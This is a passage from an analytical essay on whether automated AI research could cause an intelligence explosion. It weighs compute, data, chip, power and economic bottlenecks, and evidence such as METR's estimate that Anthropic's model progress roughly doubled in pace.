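Each of these gains has a limit. If bugs ruin a fifth of all experiments, catching every bug makes the computing power go 1.25 times as far. If stopping experiments early saves a third of the remaining computation, that adds a factor of 1.5, and if better planning makes the average experiment three times as informative, the total comes to 5.6. These figures are invented, but the total from any such list is finite. Once an AI had removed all the waste, progress would slow, because new ideas would keep getting harder to find while the number of chips stayed the same. Until then, a 5.6-fold improvement would combine with whatever extra speed came from better ideas.

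Developers could gain more by running smaller experiments. If they can learn the same thing from models a hundredth of the usual size, the same chips can run at least a hundred times as many tests. Davidson notes that OpenAI predicted the performance of one of its GPT models from runs that used about a ten-thousandth of the computation. This is good evidence that researchers can forecast how a known method will perform at a larger scale, but weaker evidence that they can pick out a new method this way, since OpenAI had already chosen the design.

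Davidson also argues that labour can in principle replace experiments completely, because enough AI workers could do a neural network's calculations in their heads. This can't help if the stock of chips is fixed, because the AI workers run on chips too, and doing the calculations this way would take far more computation than running the experiment.

His own guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This is an informed opinion, based mostly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited skilled labour, rather than a measurement. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year. The low end of that range is fairly close to the view of the sceptics he is answering.

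### Do experiments get cheaper as AI improves?

The strongest reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson point out that past efficiency gains did this for experiments as well as training runs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs in the production function then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration is again r above 1, and the fixed supply of chips is no longer a bottleneck.

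Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are those near the frontier, which keeps advancing. A company that can train its old model for half the price will use the savings to train a better one, and will then need experiments close to the new model's level. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms help the experiments and the final training run equally, so the number of frontier experiments stays the same.

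These positions are the ends of a range. Suppose experiments limit progress completely (σ = 0), and each doubling of efficiency multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^s. Eth and Davidson's case is s = 1, and the sceptics' case is s = 0. The growth equation then accelerates only if:

r > 1/s

If s is one half, so that efficiency has to quadruple before the number of useful experiments doubles, r must exceed 2 for the acceleration to continue. At Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 for r, s must exceed 0.53, and at an r of 1.2, it must exceed 0.83. A partial bottleneck can therefore stop the acceleration, and when r is close to 1, a slight one is enough.

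Davidson uses the past decade to argue against the sceptics. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it apparently didn't.

This counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but the evidence has two problems. First, the research workforce grew quickly in the same period, which could have hidden part of the effect unless labour was no help at all. Second, the larger scales made progress easier. Davidson acknowledges elsewhere that each new scale of hardware gave researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, namely methods that work only at that scale and that nobody could try before. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would stop getting these new sets of discoveries.

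A reader of Davidson's 2023 talk pointed out that universities and open-source projects have far more contributors than the leading AI companies but seem to make less progress, presumably because they lack compute. This fits a low σ, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the companies also hire many of the best researchers and keep much of what they learn secret.

### Improvements that only pay off at larger scale

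A shortage of chips could hold back AI even if researchers found plenty of good ideas, because some ideas are worth little without a large training run. In the current version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, about half the total cited earlier, which came from a previous version. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and correcting the balance between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and both gains grow with scale. Everything else they counted contributed a combined factor of about 2.6.

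Such gains can look like progress even when nobody has discovered anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers, all with the same refinement, which makes each twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The series' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, only because the transformer's advantage increases with size, but it doesn't grow when compared with ordinary transformers.

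Cunningham and colleagues use two equations to show what this could mean for self-improvement. The usual assumption is that capability C is algorithmic quality A multiplied by training compute T:

C = A × T

Under this assumption, better algorithms can raise capability forever on the same chips. They compare it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. Suppose training compute, T, stays at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 has no effect, because capability can't exceed T², which is 10,000. If the developer then doubles T to 200, capability rises to 40,000. An AI that automated research would quickly reach this limit and then have to wait for more chips.

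Under the second equation, earlier measurements could also mislead. If A is always larger than T, capability equals T². A researcher who assumes C = A × T will calculate A as C/T, which is T²/T, or T. If training compute grows fourfold in a year, this researcher will report that algorithms also improved fourfold, even if nobody changed them.

The truth is almost certainly less extreme. Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 2.6 shows that some gains are available at any scale, and they didn't test improvements in training data or anything invented after 2023. They cite an estimate that training models to reason at length before answering was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though the resulting models cost more to run. The largest model in their own experiments had only 29 million weights, and they extrapolated from those experiments to models thousands of times as large.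 If the true difference between LSTMs and transformers grows a little faster or slower than they measured, the total changes a lot. But the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total when they vary that difference by 25% either way.

Some evidence supports Cunningham and colleagues' earlier suggestion that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for other kinds of ideas. Academic laboratories, which have few chips, already do some work on getting more out of small training runs. A software intelligence explosion could plausibly continue this way, but it would require a kind of progress that has been a small part of the measured total so far.

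### Experiments on the experiments

Ho and Whitfill think that further arguments and historical data will do little to settle this debate, so they propose experiments. A company could randomly assign different compute budgets to groups of researchers and compare how much each group discovers. It could also test how often methods that work in small runs work in large ones. Researchers could measure how much past progress came from better data, because a software explosion might be less likely if much of it did.

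Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well as compute, perhaps using AI workers to reduce the cost. As a cheaper option, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. A survey like this would probably show which input is scarcer today. Like the manufacturing data, though, it would provide little evidence about σ, because a test needs changes in labour of tenfold or more to distinguish a low value from a high one.

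METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors were still making progress at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Since the agents' budget also paid for the chips their experiments used, a shortage of compute doesn't explain the plateau. The agents seem to have run out of good ideas. The result comes from a single run, but it suggests that a thousandfold increase in AI labour may help much less than a thousandfold increase in good researchers.

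The most useful test would be to train a frontier model and see whether discoveries from small experiments still hold. This is also the hardest test to arrange, because only a few companies have the chips for it.

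## Data, laboratories, chips and power

Besides compute for experiments, AI development needs inputs from further outside the feedback loop. People write the text that models learn from, laboratory experiments establish facts that computation can't, factories make new chips, and power stations supply the electricity to run them. P5 fails if a shortage of any of these holds the loop back for long.

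### How much text is left

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that public, human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. They expected AI developers to have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, and says current models' training sets are approaching that size.

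The figures count different things, but even a thirtyfold difference between them would make the text last only about four and a half years longer. The most efficient amount of training text grows roughly with the square root of training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, demand for text would slightly more than double each year.

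A software intelligence explosion would use up text more slowly than progress that comes from larger training runs. On a fixed stock of chips, a training run can't process much more text than the last one did, unless the new method needs less computation per token. A shortage of text is therefore mainly a problem for progress from larger runs. It could still slow a software intelligence explosion if software progress turns out to consist largely of better data.

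### Better data or better algorithms?

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress". In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that a large fraction of this algorithmic progress is better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's much weaker Llama 2. He attributes almost all of the difference in performance to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks used to test models.

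If he is right, that is a problem for P5, because much of that data comes from people. Millidge describes AI companies paying doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and paying for replicas of popular websites in which models can practise. He estimated the annual revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge, at around $1 billion each. He also doubts that a system that needs so much instruction in each skill will suddenly bootstrap itself to superintelligence, but admits he offers no detailed evidence.

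Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, seem to reach a more comforting conclusion. They fitted an equation to the results of 231 language models, in which progress makes a dataset of D tokens work like a larger one:

effective data = D × e^(g × years)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of data efficiency. The equation has a similar term for model size, but in the fit, most of the efficiency gains come from data. Between an early transformer from 2018 and DeepMind's Gopher from 2021, higher data efficiency accounts for 11.3% of the improvement and more efficient use of model size for 1.5%. The rest came from larger models and datasets. If models keep learning more from each token, a fixed supply of text need not become a bottleneck.

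However, Ho and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish better algorithms from better data. Suppose a developer throws out junk pages and the model then learns as much from half the text. Data efficiency doubles in their equation, but Millidge would call this data progress. Both descriptions of the past can be right, and they imply different forecasts only if it is harder to get more good data than more good ideas. Ho later wrote, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer because it includes better data.

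Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such an experiment. It combined publicly known model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7.

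This supports Millidge, but with large reservations. The models used about a millionth of the computation of a 2024 frontier model. Small models have little capacity to spare for junk, so clean data probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Many design improvements also matter mainly because they stop large training runs from failing, which a test on tiny models can't show. The two gains also overlap. Multiplying them gives 44-fold, but the measured improvement for new designs on new data was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

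Even if most progress comes from data, AI may be able to speed it up. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* relays a point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could make many such improvements by training small models on different selections of text and comparing the scores. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same scrape of the web, and the gains from choosing better pages are limited. Cunningham and colleagues likewise regard filtering as a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the practice tasks used later in training, since AI systems could help design those.

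### When AI trains on its own output

Models can write more text for training, but this risks model collapse, in which each generation learns from the output of the one before and gets worse. Suppose one sentence in a thousand uses some rare construction. If a model writes a thousand sentences for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none contains the construction, leaving the successor no example to learn from. Mistakes can also pass from one generation to the next, as silent bugs do.

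Collapse is a risk mainly when synthetic data replaces real data without being checked. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) describes three ways to prevent it: keeping the original human data in every round, adding fresh human data, and checking the synthetic data before using it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) instead bases each synthetic text on a human-written document. It trains a text generator with rewards for coherence, faithfulness to the source and coverage of what the model has not yet learned. This lets the model learn more from existing documents but adds no facts that they lack.

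Checking is the most important remedy for self-improvement, because it could in principle work without new human data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied how far it can go. In their mathematical model, an AI tries to estimate an unknown quantity θ* that links inputs x to outputs y. It generates data from its current estimate, and a verifier with its own opinion, θc, accepts a data point only if:

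|y − x·θc| ≤ r × |x| + σc

A smaller r makes the verifier stricter, and σc allows for noise. The AI then makes a new estimate from the accepted points and repeats the process. In the long run, its estimate approaches θc, the verifier's own estimate, instead of the true value. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the AI's estimate approaches θc but not the value it approaches.

Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 10.5. If an AI starts at 13 and moves to that estimate, its error falls from 3 to 0.5. But if it starts at 10.2, which is closer than the verifier's estimate, its error grows from 0.2 to 0.5.

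Yi and colleagues also tested this on a program that generates images of handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. When a verifier removed bad images, the digits ended up looking about as good as those from a program trained on all 60,000 real images, but without a verifier they degraded badly. The missing knowledge came from the verifier, so the result doesn't show that a system can gain knowledge that is in neither the system nor its verifier.

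That limit is much less severe for mathematics and code. A proof checker checks each step against fixed rules, so an AI can learn from every proof that it accepts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of a risk of collapse where answers are hard or impossible to check, such as in strategic planning, creative writing and generating scientific hypotheses. AI research also involves generating hypotheses, and an AI trained on research ideas approved by a flawed judge would learn the judge's biases.

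### Why mathematics and code give fast feedback

The same difference determines how quickly an AI can learn by trial and error. In mathematics and code, a program can judge each attempt, every attempt can start from identical conditions, and a failed attempt wastes only a little computation. The waits in this table are typical orders of magnitude.

| Field | How an AI finds out whether an attempt worked | Typical wait |
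|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A checker reads the proof | Seconds |
| Software | Automatic tests run the program | Seconds to hours |
| AI training methods | Someone trains and tests a model | Hours to months |
| Robotics | A robot tries the task | Seconds to minutes |
| Cell biology | Cells grow | Days to weeks |
| Medicine | Patients get better or worse | Months to years |
| Business | Customers and competitors respond | Weeks to years |

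If a software test takes a minute, a thousand computers can make 1.44 million attempts in a day. A hundred robots that each fold a shirt in a minute can make 144,000, provided that nothing breaks and a person or another machine unfolds the shirts. A company that judges its strategy by quarterly results gets feedback four times a year. It also can't rerun a quarter with a different strategy, so it may never learn whether the strategy or the market caused a good result.

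Physical trials can limit robot training even when each one is quick, because robots are expensive, wear out and can hurt people. An AI can reduce the number of trials by practising in simulation first, but it still needs to finish its training on real robots because simulations reproduce details such as friction slightly inaccurately.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online essay sceptical of fast takeoff, accepts that progress could be extremely fast in fields with dense, clear feedback, but doubts that the same systems will be as good at creating new concepts that change how a field works. AI research includes both kinds of work, and a new approach to learning may look worse than the old one for years, as neural networks once did.

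### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues build their distinction between narrow and broad capabilities into a model. The narrow capability helps to improve algorithms, so it feeds back into AI research. Better algorithms also raise the broad capability, which produces value in the wider economy but does not feed back into AI research.

How fast the broad capability grows depends on the pass-through, ε (epsilon), which is the percentage by which it rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%:

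growth of broad capability = ε × growth of algorithmic efficiency

Research and broad capability accelerate together if ε, the pass-through from the first to the second, stays constant. But ε may fall if the easy gains come first and further progress needs data from laboratories, factories or offices. Broad capability then accelerates only if the feedback loop speeds up research by more than ε falls.

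The example in the table assumes an r of 1.25 with no crowding, so the growth rate of efficiency rises in proportion to A^0.2. It also assumes that the pass-through falls in proportion to A^(−0.3). All figures are relative to the start.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Pass-through | Growth rate of broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
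| 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

In the last row, algorithms improve four times as fast as at the start, but AI's broader abilities improve only half as fast as they did then. Coding benchmarks would show a takeoff while someone running a hospital would see progress slow down. The exponents are invented, and nobody has measured how ε changes as algorithms improve.

The word "narrow" is also misleading. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration might cover mathematics and most programming as well as AI research, since work in all three is easy to check. That would have large but very uneven economic effects.

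The model assumes that AI research needs only narrow abilities. If choosing a research direction is a broad ability, which improves only through slow experience, then the lag in broad abilities also slows the self-improvement loop. AI's failures at designing tests and judging papers suggest that choosing a direction is partly a broad ability. But an AI company records thousands of its own experiments, successful and failed, so an AI could learn research judgement from them faster than it could learn medicine.

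### Can thinking replace the laboratory?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" in a 2008 essay for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argued that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because the answer isn't in it. He said scientists would still have to test the results of an AI's simulations against the real thing, because a simulation runs faster only by leaving something out.

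Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extended this kind of argument to the use of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limits. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers have to expand use slowly and learn from experience. Self-driving cars, for example, could handle easy roads years before any company trusted them without a driver, because rare situations turn up only after a great deal of driving.

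Simulation answers Kelly better than he allowed. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes in minutes or hours, where laboratory work could take months, and its predictions are often accurate enough to replace the experiment. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined over half a century. A substitute for an experiment may therefore need data from many slow experiments first. Where those data already exist, an AI could use them quickly.

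Better experimental design can save even more time. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium and each test takes ten days. Testing them one after another could take 27 years. A researcher who tests half of them as a mixture, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, needs ten rounds, or 100 days. She can also give each compound a different ten-digit code of zeros and ones and prepare ten mixtures at once, one for each position in the code, containing every compound with a one in that position. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's code are ones, so she can identify it after ten days.

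This works only if the compounds don't interfere with one another. As in the earlier example with cells, it doesn't shorten the ten days. Kelly is right that thinking can't replace the last experiment, but current research is a poor guide to how many experiments a much better planner would need.

These replies are weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because hospitals, courts and customers don't adopt a product sooner just because its designers planned well. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of Indian drug makers in the 1990s, who avoided expensive Western methods by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines. Even so, changing the industry took years of trials, negotiations with regulators and adaptation by companies.

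An AI developer can avoid most of these delays, though, because it can use a new model for its own research on the day training ends, without waiting for outside buyers or, usually, regulators. Slow adoption is therefore strong evidence against a sudden transformation of the economy, but much weaker evidence against fast progress inside an AI company.

### Three loops with different delays

The software loop can run on existing machines, but AI can also improve its own hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the software loop from two hardware loops, one that improves chip technology and one that produces more chips. If software feedback alone is too weak to accelerate progress, adding the hardware loops might be enough, but their gains take longer. The delays in the table are rough minimums for today's industry.

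| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before the gain returns to AI research | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Code, data and training methods | A test and sometimes a training run | Hours to months |
| Chip design | What each chip can do | Making, testing, mass-producing and installing a new chip | About a year |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Building and equipping a factory, then making the chips | Two to four years |

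Even if an AI could design a much better chip in an afternoon, it would take nine months to a year to manufacture and install the first large batch, assuming the first design had no serious fault. An advanced silicon wafer takes three or four months to go through hundreds of manufacturing steps. The manufacturer would need one such period for prototypes, perhaps two months for testing, and another such period for the first large batch, followed by packaging and installation. Each fault in the silicon would add another few months. Bugs therefore take much longer to fix in chips than in software, so careful checking before manufacture would be one of the best uses of AI labour.

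Increasing chip production takes longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC broke ground on its first advanced factory in Arizona in April 2021 and began volume production there in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later. Building a factory in Taiwan is faster but still takes around two years. TSMC blamed part of the delay in Arizona on a shortage of skilled workers, which AI could ease by instructing less experienced workers or eventually directing robots. But a new factory also needs machines from a few suppliers, which would have to expand their own factories first.

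Existing factories could shift to AI chips much sooner, by making fewer chips for phones and laptops. That gives a one-time increase, and other components may not keep up. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory. Micron, one of the three main producers, has said that this memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. As manufacturers moved production to it, ordinary memory also became scarce, and prices rose steeply from late 2025. Micron began building a new memory factory in Idaho in 2023 and said in December 2025 that it expected the first wafers in mid-2027. A six-month takeoff that started today would be over before that factory produced anything.

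Companies can build data centres faster than chip factories. Elon Musk's company xAI says it took 122 days in 2024 to install 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis. It used portable gas turbines because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time. That pace is close to a best case. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power project completed in the United States in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request for a grid connection to operation. Data centre developers can avoid that wait by generating power on site, but by 2025 the makers of large gas turbines had order backlogs of several years.

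Local opposition adds to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local pushback led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over the last three years. Some of them may have moved elsewhere, and opposition hasn't stopped the overall expansion. The same paper cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. But more intelligence doesn't easily overcome local opposition, because a planning committee can refuse permission however well an AI designed the building, and faster progress might make the neighbours more hostile.

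### The economic loop

All this construction needs money, and some of it comes from the loop described earlier, in which a better model brings in revenue that helps to pay for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, now treating chips as part of the system. In simplified form, leaving out the effect of money spent on data, the condition is:

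core loop + 6.5 × m + 6.5 × m × r × s > 1

Here m is the percentage increase in a company's budget for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and s is the share of research spending that goes to compute. As before, 6.5 is the gain in index points from multiplying training compute by e. The second term covers chips for training, and the third covers chips for research.

The earlier estimate of 9% more research per index point makes the core loop about 0.59, which is too weak to accelerate progress by itself. With r at 1 and s at two-thirds, the other terms make up the difference if m is about 4%. At that rate, a company's budget would not quite double over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This is a modest requirement, since data cited by Cunningham and colleagues show that the revenue of leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year.

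On these rough numbers, the economic loop is strong enough to make progress accelerate when it would otherwise slow down. But some of the growth in revenue came from finding new customers for existing models rather than from better models. The condition also assumes that the supply of chips grows as fast as spending, which is false if companies bid for the same chips and only drive up the price. Most importantly, the condition determines only whether progress accelerates, not how long it takes to turn the money into working chips.

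80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* illustrates how the delay could become the main limit. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a professional, it might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. At $20, each hour's profit would pay to run nine more chips for an hour. Companies would have a strong incentive to buy as many chips as they could, and factories couldn't make them fast enough.

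Before that point, the risk of overbuying slows the loop. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on why his company couldn't just buy $1 trillion of compute a year in 2027. A company has to order chips long before it knows how much it will earn from them. If it plans for revenue to grow tenfold and it grows only fivefold, the company has half the money it expected, which Amodei said could bankrupt it.

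The loop through the whole economy is slower still. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. If they are right, AI companies can't count on a much richer world to pay for their growth. If OpenAI's compute spending tripled every year from the $50 billion planned for 2026, it would exceed $12 trillion by 2031, about a tenth of the world's current output.

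### What AI could do with the chips already installed

A software intelligence explosion wouldn't have to wait for any of this. The number of AI workers that a stock of chips can run is roughly:

workers = chips × tokens per second from each chip / tokens per second that one worker needs

Suppose that a company has a million chips, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, and that an AI generating ten tokens a second does the work of one researcher. The company could run 100 million AI researchers. If the AI needs a hundred times as many tokens to match a researcher's results, the number falls to one million, and to 500,000 if half the chips are running experiments. These inputs are illustrative, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

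Published estimates of how many AIs could run at once vary just as widely. 80,000 Hours uses a figure of 270 million, which would become 540 million a year later because chip production doubles about once a year. Eth and Davidson estimated that a single developer could run hundreds of thousands of the systems available in early 2025. Even the lower figure is far more than the few thousand people who work at a leading AI company, but having more copies doesn't necessarily mean there is enough useful and different work for them to do.

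If algorithmic efficiency then rose a hundredfold, the company could run 50 million workers instead of 500,000 on the same chips, or fewer, more capable ones. They could rewrite much of the world's software, search for proofs, analyse decades of published experiments and plan new ones. They could also prepare the hardware loops by designing chips, checking the designs for faults and working out how to get more from existing factories.

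The stock of chips would still grow during a takeoff, because those already on order would keep arriving. At 3.3-fold a year, the world's computing capacity grows about 1.8-fold in six months. Five years of algorithmic progress at the recent rate is a 243-fold gain, so in a takeoff that compressed this progress into six months, software would contribute far more than new hardware. Slow factories are therefore a weak objection to such a takeoff if the software feedback is strong, but a decisive one otherwise. With strong feedback, the AI workers would finish designing better chips months before anyone could deliver the first batch.

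## Whether AI research has sped up so far

The strength of the software feedback depends on P2, the premise that better AI makes AI research faster. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. This supports P2, but a doubling is far from a fast takeoff, since five years of progress at the earlier rate would still take two and a half years. The AI companies' own figures are often much larger, because most measure something other than progress.

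### Code, polls and tests at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic reported both figures itself, and says the second almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

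More code doesn't necessarily mean more research progress. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge said would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years, because nobody had planned to make them. Faster coding also doesn't shorten the wait for experiments or code review, although AI can take over some of the review. Anthropic found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

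The fourfold speedup mentioned earlier comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, staff using the best internal model put their gain at about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed with AI, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold median increase in the value of their work.

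Tests with a fixed goal avoid the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how slow the original program is, so Mythos Preview's result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

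Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research project. It found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025.

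The 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than people, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person's choice was strong, the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because it compares models on the same moments, though the judge was itself a Claude model.

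### How much research Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to rate its work from Slack messages and other internal records.

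Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

These percentages don't show how much faster research became. Suppose they are shares of working time. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the 64% or so on which it works closely with people, research would be about 2.4 times as fast, with most of the gain coming from work that Claude doesn't lead.

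### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human staff's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. A day an agent spends on a failed idea counts the same as a day in which it makes a discovery.

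The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding by AI also measures use. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The rise shows how quickly researchers adopted the tools, but it can't continue for long.

People still steer much of the work. They had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents spent very little of their output on high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had far more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures do.

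### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, where they interviewed staff and saw data on computing power and on unreleased models. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

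METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. But METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

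If overall progress doubled while training compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress must have more than doubled. If compute and software had each contributed half of the earlier progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If 80% of that acceleration came from AI, AI alone would have made software progress 2.6 times as fast. That would average about 6% per index point over the 16 points in the earlier calibration, well below the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The latest points may have added more than the average, however.

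METR's result also makes an earlier statement by Anthropic poor evidence that AI has not doubled the speed of the company's research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had passed two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says that the models of mid-July may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

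There are several reasons not to lean too heavily on METR's figure:

- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders can't check the reasoning.
- The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Progress on research judgement may be slower.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.
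- Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the company's models. It also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and found no convincing evidence that any would take effect in the next 12 months. This finding is relevant to P5, but METR isn't confident in it and changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

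### Why the industry's trend looks steadier

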